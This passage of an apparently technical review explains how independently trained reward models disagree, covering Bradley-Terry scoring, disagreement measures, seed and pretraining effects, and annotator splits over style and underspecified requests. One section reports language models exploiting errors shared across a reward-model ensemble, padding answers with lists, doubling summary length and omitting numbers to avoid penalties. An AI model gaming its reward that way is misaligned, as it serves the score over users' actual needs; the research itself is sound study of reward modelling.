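# Where Independently Trained Reward Models Disagree: Contested Values, Ambiguous Requests and Style

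## Reward models and how their disagreement is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a language model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This last stage uses the reward model instead of annotators because human judgement is slow and expensive to collect.

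Many reward models are now public, and a benchmark called RewardBench ranks them by how often they pick the better response. Models that rank well can still prefer different answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten well-ranked models score every token (a word or a fragment of one) in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model placed "freedom" above "love", while another from the same developer favoured "love" and "wonder".

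Conflicts like this could be most common on prompts where people's values clash, on requests too vague to have one right answer, or on matters of presentation such as length. Finding out which requires independently trained reward models, meaning models produced by separate training runs. The runs may differ in random seed, preference data or base model, which is the language model whose weights a reward model starts from. It also requires a definition of conflict that accounts for some peculiarities of reward scores, which come from the way the models learn.

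### Learning from preference pairs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. A developer takes an existing language model and adds a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a score. The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response that annotators preferred.

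Since the label is a choice and the model's output is a score, training needs an assumption that connects them. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

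P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward margin, the difference between the two scores.

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The margin is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, in which case the training step narrows the margin. Over many labels on the same pair, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose A, so in principle a margin of 1 is correct for a pair on which 73% of people prefer A.

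In practice, most pairs carry a single label or majority verdict, which shows only which response was preferred. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices do not reveal which preference is stronger. The reward model has to infer strength by generalising across many comparisons, so two models can agree on the better response in every pair but differ each time on how much better it is.

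### Why raw scores do not compare

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both 2.0 and 1.0 leaves the probability at 73%. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A model could add 8 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 3 from the score of every answer about tax law without changing its training loss, because no preference pair compares a cooking answer with a tax answer. If one reward model gives two responses 2 and 1 and another gives them −7 and −8, the two models agree completely, including on the margin, although their scores for the first response differ by nine points.

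This causes problems for ensembles, which are groups of reward models scoring the same responses. Taking the lowest score in the group, for instance, would favour whichever model had the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Reward models also differ in scale, so a margin of half a point may be enormous in one model and negligible in another. In theory, the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the scale, since a margin of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore treats scores under the Bradley-Terry model as determined up to an added constant. In practice, Christian and colleagues found that average scores on the "greatest thing" prompt ranged from −30.4 to 16.6 across models,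 and variances from under 0.001 to about 12, over the tokens that all ten vocabularies share. Some developers do not use the Bradley-Terry loss at all. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative that trains the model to reproduce annotators' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

Rescaling helps somewhat. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lowest score in the dataset and dividing by its range. They then compare two models by the gap between their margins. But that gap can be large even when the models agree on the ranking. If one model favours the first response by 0.9 and the other favours it by 0.1, the gap is 0.8. If one favours the first response by 0.2 and the other favours the second by 0.2, the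 gap is only 0.4, even though the models disagree on the ranking. The arbitrary prompt constants also affect the range, so a model whose constants vary widely ends up with margins that look smaller than they should.

### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of response pairs that two reward models rank in opposite order. It uses only which response each model scores higher, so the models' scores don't need to be on the same scale. Identical models disagree on 0% of pairs, and two models that each choose at random disagree on about 50%. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data, changing only the random seed, and the models disagreed on between 10% and 22% of pairs.

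A drawback of counting reversals is that every reversal counts the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that assign one option probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. A count of choices records full disagreement, although the models barely differ, and it records full agreement when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51. Goel and colleagues instead calculate how often the models would agree if each drew its choice at random from its own probabilities, which gives 49.98% for the first pair and 50.98% for the second. Comparisons of reward models should therefore look at margins as well as reversals, since a kind of prompt that produces many near-ties will produce many conflicts of little consequence.

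When a prompt has more than two responses, researchers usually measure agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so a tau of 0.6 means that 20% of pairs are reversed if there are no ties. Spearman's coefficient squares the differences in rank, so large displacements lower it more. Suppose one model ranks four responses W, X, Y, Z. If a second model ranks them X, W, Z, Y, it reverses two of the six pairs, and Spearman's coefficient is 0.6. If a third ranks them Y, W, X, Z, it also reverses two pairs, but its coefficient with the first model is 0.4 because Y has moved two places.

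The same thing happens at larger scale. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports a simulation of judges that agree with human choices on the same share of pairs and differ only in which pairs they get wrong. Their rank correlation with the human order fell sharply as the errors moved from closely matched items to items far apart in quality. If one study reports a share of reversed pairs and another reports a rank correlation, similar numbers may therefore reflect quite different situations.

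The third measure is the spread of scores in an ensemble, usually the variance or standard deviation across its members. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the predominant way to quantify a reward model's uncertainty. In the simplest version, the members differ in random seed, and some researchers also resample the training data for each member. In training, Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation from the average score, which lowers the reward for responses on which the members differ. But spread describes uncertainty about a single response, so it doesn't show whether the members rank two responses differently. If three members score one response 1, 2 and 3 and its rival 0, 1 and 2, respectively, both responses have the same spread, yet all three members score the first higher. The spread of the margin between the two scores comes closer to measuring conflict,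 and the prompt constants cancel.

### Models with models, models with people, people with people

Three kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. Model disagreement means two or more reward models rank the same responses differently. A reward model can also disagree with human choices, which is what benchmarks measure. Annotator disagreement means people who label the same preference pair choose different responses.

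Christian and colleagues measured disagreement both between reward models and between reward models and people. They collected rankings from a website where visitors choose between things, people and concepts drawn from Wikipedia, with about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users, and had the ten reward models score the same items. The average Kendall's tau was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means about 22% of item pairs were reversed between models and about 35% between models and people. The models therefore agreed with one another considerably more than with these users, who were not a representative sample and also saw pictures.

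Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement between people in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several annotators had labelled each pair. After setting aside pairs on which no annotator had a strong preference, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

None of these figures determines the others. Where annotators split evenly over a pair, two reward models can both pick the first response, agreeing with each other while each contradicts half the annotators. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the correlation between one large reward model's scores and human ratings falls from 0.246 on a full set of 500 examples to 0.108 on the 325 with the most divided annotators. This drop is evidence that reward models track people less well where people are divided, but not that reward models disagree with each other there, because the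 same drop would appear if every reward model gave identical rankings.

### Equal accuracy does not mean agreement

Reward model benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which a model gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. Two models with the same accuracy can still make quite different choices.

Two reward models that are each right on 65 of the same 100 preference pairs can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 70% of them, and the range can't be narrowed from their accuracy alone. If both err on the same 35 pairs, they never disagree, because each pair has only one wrong response to choose. If they err on entirely separate pairs, exactly one of them is right on 70 pairs, and they disagree on all 70.

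Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out the general case while comparing image classifiers with human observers. If two deciders have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a share

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the items. For two models at 65% this comes to 0.4225 + 0.1225, or 54.5%, which leaves 45.5% disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues then take the agreement actually observed, subtract the expected agreement, and divide by the most that could have been gained (1 minus the expected agreement). The result, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones.

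Actual reward models seem to share some of their errors. Those in *Helping or Herding?* had average accuracies between 66% and 71% on two preference tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a helpful dialogue. Unrelated errors at that level would produce disagreement on 41% to 45% of pairs, but models whose base models came from separate pretraining runs disagreed on 19% to 22%, roughly half as much. This comparison is loose because the accuracies come from annotated pairs and the disagreement from freshly generated responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ten AI judges, which are related to reward models but are language models prompted to pick the better response. Their errors on the second version of RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.206, which fell to 0.111 after an adjustment for item difficulty, so part of the correlation came from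 items that were hard for all the judges.

The chance level also complicates comparisons between kinds of prompt. Two models that are each right on 90% of arithmetic pairs can disagree on at most 20% of them, and would disagree on 18% if their errors were unrelated. If the same two models each match the annotators on only 60% of pairs about values, unrelated errors would produce disagreement on 48%. The difficulty of predicting the labels would be enough to explain the gap between 18% and 48%, without any difference in the values that the models had absorbed. On questions of value, the label also depends on who did the labelling.

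### Contested prompts, underspecified requests and style

A contested prompt is one where people prefer different responses because they hold different moral or political values. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other starts listing methods. Someone who thinks hitting an animal is cruel will choose differently from someone who considers a light smack ordinary training, and no further detail from the user would make them agree.

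An underspecified request has several reasonable readings, and the better response depends on information the user did not give. Another user in the same collection asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself, in character, as a robust and scalable server. The other prints a database command prompt and waits for input. The user could have wanted either, and a single follow-up question would settle which.

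Response style is how a response is presented (its length, format, tone and technical level), not what it says. For example, when a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response is 356 words long and numbers the factors to consider, while the other is 53 words long. Style is a property of the responses rather than the prompt, so a conflict over style can occur on any prompt, including a contested one.

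The categories overlap. The necklace question is also underspecified, since the user never says whom the gift is for. Zhang and colleagues allowed several causes for each example. Three of them independently sorted 50 new examples from each dataset, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on one and 0.58 on the other. That agreement is respectable for a task like this, but small differences between categories may come from how the examples were sorted.

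Refusals can fall under contested values, ambiguous requests or style. Zhang and colleagues put them in a separate class, which includes the pet example because one response declines on moral grounds. But a response may also decline because the request is unclear. Given a garbled sum, one assistant replied that it could not evaluate the expression, while another offered a possible interpretation. When both responses refuse, the choice between them may depend on tone. Counting every refusal under contested values would inflate that category with conflicts that have little to do with morals.

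### Rate and share

The claim that model disagreement "concentrates" on contested prompts can mean either that models disagree at a higher rate on those prompts or that most disagreements occur there. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, if 20 of 1,000 preference pairs are contested, and the models disagree on half of the contested pairs and a quarter of the rest, the disagreement rate is twice as high on contested pairs, but they account for only 10 of the 255 disagreements.

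| Kind of pair | Pairs | Rate of disagreement | Conflicts | Share of all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 20 | 50% | 10 | 4% |
| Ordinary | 980 | 25% | 245 | 96% |

The two models conflict on half of the contested pairs, which is twice the ordinary rate and the rate expected if both chose at random, but these pairs supply only 10 of the 255 conflicts. At these rates, contested pairs would have to make up a third of the dataset to account for half the conflicts. Their share of the conflicts depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the models, so it changes when the same two models move from a coding assistant to a political discussion forum, even if both rates stay the same.

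A developer deciding where to spend a budget for extra labels will want the share, while someone worried about how a model handles abortion or immigration will want the rate. Rates for rare kinds of prompt are uncertain. If 10 of 20 pairs conflict, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%, and the bottom of that range is barely above the ordinary rate of 25%.

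Some studies can't be used to calculate a disagreement rate because they deliberately select pairs on which reward models disagree. Luo and colleagues ran a competition among ten reward models, using 1,000 prompts with five responses each. For every two models, they kept the ten response pairs with the largest gap between the models' margins, for a total of 450 pairs. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the most successful reward model on 91.6% of the selected pairs involving it and with the least successful on 24.9%. This is a sensible way to find out which of two models to trust when they disagree, but it discards the ordinary pairs needed to calculate a rate. Sorting the 450 pairs by topic would therefore show only what the most extreme disagreements are about.

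## How random seeds, training data and pretraining produce disagreement

Some disagreement between reward models comes from chance in training rather than from values, ambiguity or style, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Fine-tuning, the stage that turns a language model into a reward model, uses a random seed that sets the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the preference pairs. The pairs themselves are a sample of the comparisons the developer could have collected. The base model also comes from a pretraining run with its own seed. If chance alone produces a lot of disagreement, two models that differ over abortion or bullet points may differ only by chance. The amount of disagreement due to chance is therefore the baseline for judging disagreement on any particular kind of prompt.

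### The fine-tuning seed

In a controlled test, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Comparing two models from the same pretraining run isolates the effect of the fine-tuning seed.

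The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs from the training datasets, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points on the summarisation and dialogue tasks. Yet when two models from the same pretraining run scored two new responses to a prompt, they preferred different ones 10% to 14% of the time. This disagreement did not fall with model size, and on summaries it rose from 10% for the smallest models to 14% for the largest.

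### The preference data

There is less evidence on what happens when only the preference data change. The closest test is an older paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), which built ensembles from a single pretrained model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. It gave each member a new random scoring layer, then trained the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. Some ensembles trained every member on all the data, while others used a coin flip to either double-count or drop each comparison for each member, so that each trained on a different random half.

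Training each ensemble member on a different half of the data ought to make the members more varied, and their disagreement a better warning of mistakes. To test this against known answers, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full human dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained the ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. They then compared the variance among the members on each pair with the error in the ensemble's prediction. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.36, even with 42 members. Using different halves of the data raised it slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

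This result shows how informative the disagreement was, but not how much there was. Two random halves of one dataset also share annotators and instructions, so the test leaves out the most interesting way preference data can differ. In a related 2022 experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and others trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, optimised a language model against one and used the other to measure progress. Scores from both reward models improved, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point.

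Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model, and suggested training several language models instead. The five T5 pretrainings test that suspicion directly.

### The pretraining seed

Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on 19% to 22% of pairs, compared with 10% to 14% for models that share a run. The runs had the same architecture and drew on the same collection of web text. They differed only in their starting weights and the passages sampled from that collection, differences that most developers would consider trivial.

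Still, changing the fine-tuning seed alone produces between half and three-quarters of the disagreement found between models that share only the training recipe. On both tasks, this proportion was highest for the largest models. Base models from different companies differ in far more than a seed, and reward models built on Meta's Llama favour different values from those built on Google's Gemma.

### More responses and more training widen the gap

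In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 responses, reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same one only 39% to 45% of the time, across both tasks and all model sizes. Models from the same pretraining run agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

The scores suggest that picking a different one of the 16 responses matters somewhat, though it might not matter much if several were about equally good. When the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 summaries, they gave their choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a single summary. Models from other pretraining runs gave the same choices an average of only 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared. When models from the same pretraining run did the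 scoring, about a ninth disappeared.

Some shortfall is inevitable, because picking the highest of 64 noisy scores favours summaries that the first reward model overrates, and a second model will overrate them too only if it makes the same mistakes. The shortfall is smaller when both models come from the same pretraining run, which suggests that reward models inherit some of their mistakes from pretraining.

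Reward models also disagree more as reinforcement learning proceeds. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt and had the reward models rank them. The average rank correlation between reward models fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. The correlation was also lower for reward models from different pretraining runs.

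Their explanation is that preference data leave reward models underspecified. Many different reward models fit the data equally well, and the data constrain scores only for responses similar to those the annotators saw. Once the language model starts writing unusual responses, the reward models extrapolate differently. This makes types of prompt harder to compare, because how often reward models disagree on political questions, for example, depends on where the responses came from as well as on the questions.

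### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Averaging several reward models helps, and it would remove most errors if each model's mistakes were independent of the others'. When a single 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model rated its pick higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an average of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% for five with different pretraining seeds.

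All the members of an ensemble of reward models can make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every member gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the user's request. Reinforcement learning exploits such mistakes. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's responses contained them, and the same happened with three of the five members individually. Summaries doubled in length under a similar ensemble. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid numerical errors.

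Eisenstein and colleagues note that the reward models in an ensemble tend to differ on borderline cases, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. So low disagreement doesn't show that reward models are right. It is especially weak evidence about style, because if every model has learned to score lists or longer responses higher, that bias won't produce disagreement.

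### Ten reward heads on a frozen base

Training 25 complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use a shortcut. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) first trained one complete reward model from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on a mixture of about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze everything except the scoring layer, added nine more scoring layers (or "heads"), and trained all ten for another half pass over the same data. Each head acts as a separate reward model.

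*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) reports how much the ten heads vary in each category of RewardBench. The chat category contains ordinary requests to an assistant. Hard chat contains trickier pairs of responses, in which the worse one may, for instance, answer a subtly different question. The safety category tests when a model should refuse, and the reasoning category covers mathematics and code. Scores run from 1 to 20.

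| Category | Variance of the preferred response's score (mean) | Variance of the margin (mean) | Variance of the margin (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The two measures rank the categories quite differently. Chat has the least variation in raw scores but the most in margins. Reasoning has more raw variation than chat, but almost all of it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. From the raw scores alone, the heads would appear to disagree about every category to a similar degree, and most about safety.

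I don't think the margin columns are strong enough evidence that reward models disagree most on open-ended conversation and least where there is a right answer.

A large variance in the margin produces reversals only if the average margin is small. Suppose the average margin on a chat pair is 8 points. With a variance of 2.37, the standard deviation is about 1.5, and all ten heads will almost certainly prefer the same response. If the average margin on a hard chat pair is 0.3 and the variance is 0.80, more than a third of heads would prefer the other response. These two margins are invented, but given the published variances, either category could have more reversals.

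Banerjee and colleagues argue that the variation in margins reflects real differences in what the heads have learned, because heads that differed only by an added constant would have identical margins. But the margins would also vary if the heads differed only in scale, which doesn't change any ranking.

The frozen base creates a further problem. For each prompt and response, it produces a list of 2,048 numbers, z, and a head computes its score as a weighted sum of them, w · z. The margin between responses A and B is therefore

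w · (z_A − z_B)

If the base produces nearly the same numbers for both responses, every head will give a margin near zero, and the heads will appear to agree whatever the topic. Doubling the difference between z_A and z_B quadruples the variance of the margin. The base may produce almost identical numbers for a correct program and the same program with one bug, which could explain the tiny figure for reasoning even if the heads don't agree on which program is better.

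A frozen base also hides every difference that comes from pretraining and most of those that come from fine-tuning. The ten heads have 20,480 weights between them, while the base they share has more than two billion. The heads' possible disagreements also depend on what the base has learned to represent. In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, methods that rely on a fixed base did much better when that base had already gone through extensive reward training than when it was a general-purpose language model.

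### Whether disagreement signals a mistake

In a newer experiment, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*) trained five preference models, each on a separate set of prompts and with its own seed. A preference model reads two responses together and returns the probability that the first is better. An AI judge supplied all the labels, so a mistake in this experiment is a disagreement with that judge, not necessarily with people.

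Formenti and colleagues sorted 37,614 new comparisons into ten equal groups by the variance of the five predictions. The ensemble's average prediction matched the judge on 92.0% of comparisons in the lowest-variance group, and accuracy fell with each successive group, to 59.4% in the highest. Disagreement therefore helped predict errors, but the overall error rate was 24.3%, so the most disputed tenth of comparisons contained only about a sixth of all errors. In a random pair of one error and one correct prediction, the error had the higher variance 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

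Some of the fall in accuracy probably comes from near-ties. The same difference in margin changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 1. Margins of −0.5 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of 38% and 62%, while margins of 3.5 and 4.5 correspond to 97% and 99%. Sorting by the variance of probabilities therefore moves near-ties towards the top, and any model is most likely to get those wrong.

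In the second half of the experiment, disagreement among the preference models rose while the ensemble's error rate fell. Formenti and colleagues trained two language models as opponents. One wrote a response, and the other wrote an alternative designed to make the five preference models disagree as much as possible. Average variance nearly tripled, from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the ensemble contradicted the judge on only 19.4% of the resulting comparisons, against 34.3% of those written by the untrained language models. Within the new comparisons, the ensemble was still more likely to be wrong on the disputed ones, so variance works better for ranking comparisons from one source than for comparing sources. The same caution applies to comparing variance on moral questions with variance on coding questions.

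### Lack of knowledge and divided labels

A prediction near 50% can mean that the model hasn't learned which response people prefer, or that it has learned that people are divided. Statisticians call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to separate them with an ensemble. Let p be the probability that one model gives to the first response winning. Then

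total variance = variance of p across the models + average of p(1 − p)

The first term measures how much the models differ, which represents lack of knowledge. The second measures how unpredictable the label is under each model's predictions, which represents divided labels.

If every model predicts 0.5, the variance across the models is 0 and p(1 − p) is 0.25 for each, so the total is 0.25, all of it uncertainty about the label. If half the models predict 0.02 and half predict 0.98, the average is still 0.5, so a developer who looks only at the average can't tell this case from the first. Each prediction is now 0.48 from the average, so the variance across the models is 0.48², or 0.2304, and p(1 − p) is 0.0196 for each. The total is again 0.25, but 92% of it comes from disagreement between the models.

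Counting reversals can also miss the difference, because near-ties count as much as wide margins. Three models at 0.499 and three at 0.501 produce as many reversals as the models at 0.02 and 0.98. If people are evenly split on a contested question and every reward model has learned this perfectly, all the margins will be close to zero and the seed will determine which response scores higher. The models will then seem to disagree about values, even though they all predict a nearly even split. Small models may be more prone to this, since *RewardUQ* found that the predictions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model clustered nearer to 0.5 than those of a 4-billion-parameter model.

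The label "lack of knowledge" can also be misleading. If one reward model learned from annotators who nearly all preferred the first response, and another from annotators who nearly all preferred the second, both may correctly predict what their own annotators prefer. The formula would still assign their disagreement to the first term. Training each model on more labels from its own group would not reduce the disagreement, but training both on the pooled labels should.

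Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can lead to a poor choice of which pairs to label. Gleave and Irving tried to reduce labelling by requesting labels only for the pairs on which a reward model's prediction was closest to 50%, but the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. They suspect that people's choices on many of these pairs are close to random, so the model learned little from each label. Choosing the pairs with the most variance across an ensemble should avoid this problem, but it also did no better than random choice, probably because the ensemble's variance was a poor guide to its errors.

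### Disagreement by type of prompt

A limited literature search found no study that directly sorts disagreements between independently trained reward models by whether they come from contested prompts, underspecified requests or style. Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a grid of reward models like the one Eisenstein and colleagues built, run it on preference pairs already sorted by cause, and report reversals and margins for each cause.

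The RewardBench figures from the ten heads come closest to separating disagreements over contested values, ambiguous requests and style, but the benchmark's categories don't match these three. Its safety category, for instance, mixes moral judgement with ambiguity about what the user intends, and its chat category could include all three kinds of disagreement.

*Beyond the Binary* (2024) separates prompts with a single correct answer from subjective prompts with several acceptable ones, and notes that in many pairs the two responses paraphrase each other. Reward models matched users' preferences less well in the categories where annotators disagreed more. This result compares models with people, so it doesn't show how much the models disagree with one another.

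Accuracy figures for separate kinds of prompt still give a minimum rate of disagreement between two models, which is the gap between their accuracies. If one model is right on 90 of 100 pairs and another is right on 30 of them, the first must be right and the second wrong on at least 60 pairs.

In its safety tests, *RewardBench* (2024) found that some reward models, including UltraRM-13b, did poorly on prompts that an assistant should refuse but well on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Others had the opposite pattern, favouring refusals in both cases. If one model were right on 90% of the first kind of prompt and 30% of the second, and another had those figures reversed, both would be 60% accurate on an equal mix, yet they would disagree on at least 60% of the pairs of responses. Refusals are one area where public reward models clearly conflict. But these models differ in base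 model, preference data and training method, so the results don't show which of these is responsible.

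## Whether divided annotators produce divided reward models

Differences in seeds and pretraining runs can make reward models disagree on any kind of prompt, including prompts on which people agree. Divided annotators could add to this disagreement. If half of a group prefers one response and half prefers the other, reward models trained on the group's labels might split too. The Bradley-Terry model turns this idea into a numerical prediction in two steps. The split in votes predicts the margin between the two responses' rewards, and that margin predicts how often reward models conflict. Data from real annotators contradict the first step and leave the second untested.

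### From vote shares to conflicts

Let p be the share of people who prefer response A to response B, and let m be the margin that a reward model gives A. Averaged over many labels, the training penalty for this pair is

−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(m))

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this expression is σ(m) − p, so the penalty is lowest where σ(m) = p. Solving for m gives

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

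The margin should be 2.20 if 90% of people prefer A, 0.41 if 60% do, and 0 if they split evenly.

Suppose that two separately trained reward models both learn this margin, m, but each adds an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each model then prefers A with probability q = Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models rank the pair in opposite orders with probability 2q(1 − q).

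| Share preferring A | Margin | Conflicts if s = 0.5 | Conflicts if s = 1 | Conflicts if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3% | 23% | 41% |
| 90% | 2.20 | under 0.1% | 3% | 23% |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the models conflict about 3% of the time when 90% of people agree, 45% of the time when 60% agree, and 50% of the time when people split evenly. The value of 1 is an assumption, and the conflict rate on lopsided pairs depends heavily on it. But for any fixed amount of noise, the models conflict more often when people are more evenly divided. Conflicts on evenly split pairs should also be mild, because both models' margins are close to zero.

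The formula for m treats each pair separately, but a reward model has to fit a whole dataset with one score per response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if some set of scores can reproduce every vote share, the best Bradley-Terry fit does so. Such scores don't always exist. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both margins are 1, so the margin between A and C has to be 2, which means an 88% vote for A. If the actual vote is 60%, no set of scores fits, and training produces the closest fit on average, with more weight on comparisons that appear more often.

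A divided population can break the restriction completely. For example, three equal groups might rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so every margin is zero despite the two-to-one majority on each pair.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues provide the best available test of the first step, because they released the individual labels for two datasets that previously had only aggregated ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each labelled by four of its 189 annotators, who compared the two responses directly and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labelled by three to five of roughly 1,000 US-based annotators, who rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5.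 Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the gaps between these ratings, counting one point as a slight preference and more as a significant one.

Disagreement rates were 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, but they are hard to compare because MultiPref's annotators chose between responses, while HelpSteer2's rated each response separately. Agreement was low in both datasets, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

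A split vote among four people is also weak evidence that the wider population is divided. If 90% of people preferred the first response in every pair, four randomly chosen annotators would still disagree on 34% of pairs. So the 39% in MultiPref could include many pairs with a fairly clear winner.

To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories.

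| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

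The columns add up to about 160%, because one pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. It covers disagreements over how much detail, explanation or illustration a response should have. About a fifth of divided pairs in each dataset involve an underspecified task. Errors appear in the table because annotators may miss a mistake, or notice it and differ on how much it matters. The samples are small. If a figure of 20% comes from 100 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 29%.

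None of the ten categories covers moral or political opinion as such. The morally loaded examples, such as a request to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government, all appear under refusals. The table has no row for disagreements over two responses that both answer a question about immigration but lean in different directions. Such pairs were probably rare, since categories built from 200 randomly chosen pairs would otherwise be likely to include one for them. But their rarity reflects what was in the datasets. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic collection on harmful requests, which probably helps explain why refusals on safety grounds cause 16% of its disagreements and none of those sampled from HelpSteer2.

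The table therefore shows that people who label ordinary assistant requests disagree mostly about style. It doesn't measure how strongly they would disagree about a political question.

### Decisive margins on divided pairs

According to the derivation, a reward model should give small margins to pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each dataset, they trained one version on the majority verdicts and another on every individual label. They then recorded, for held-out pairs, the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 50%.

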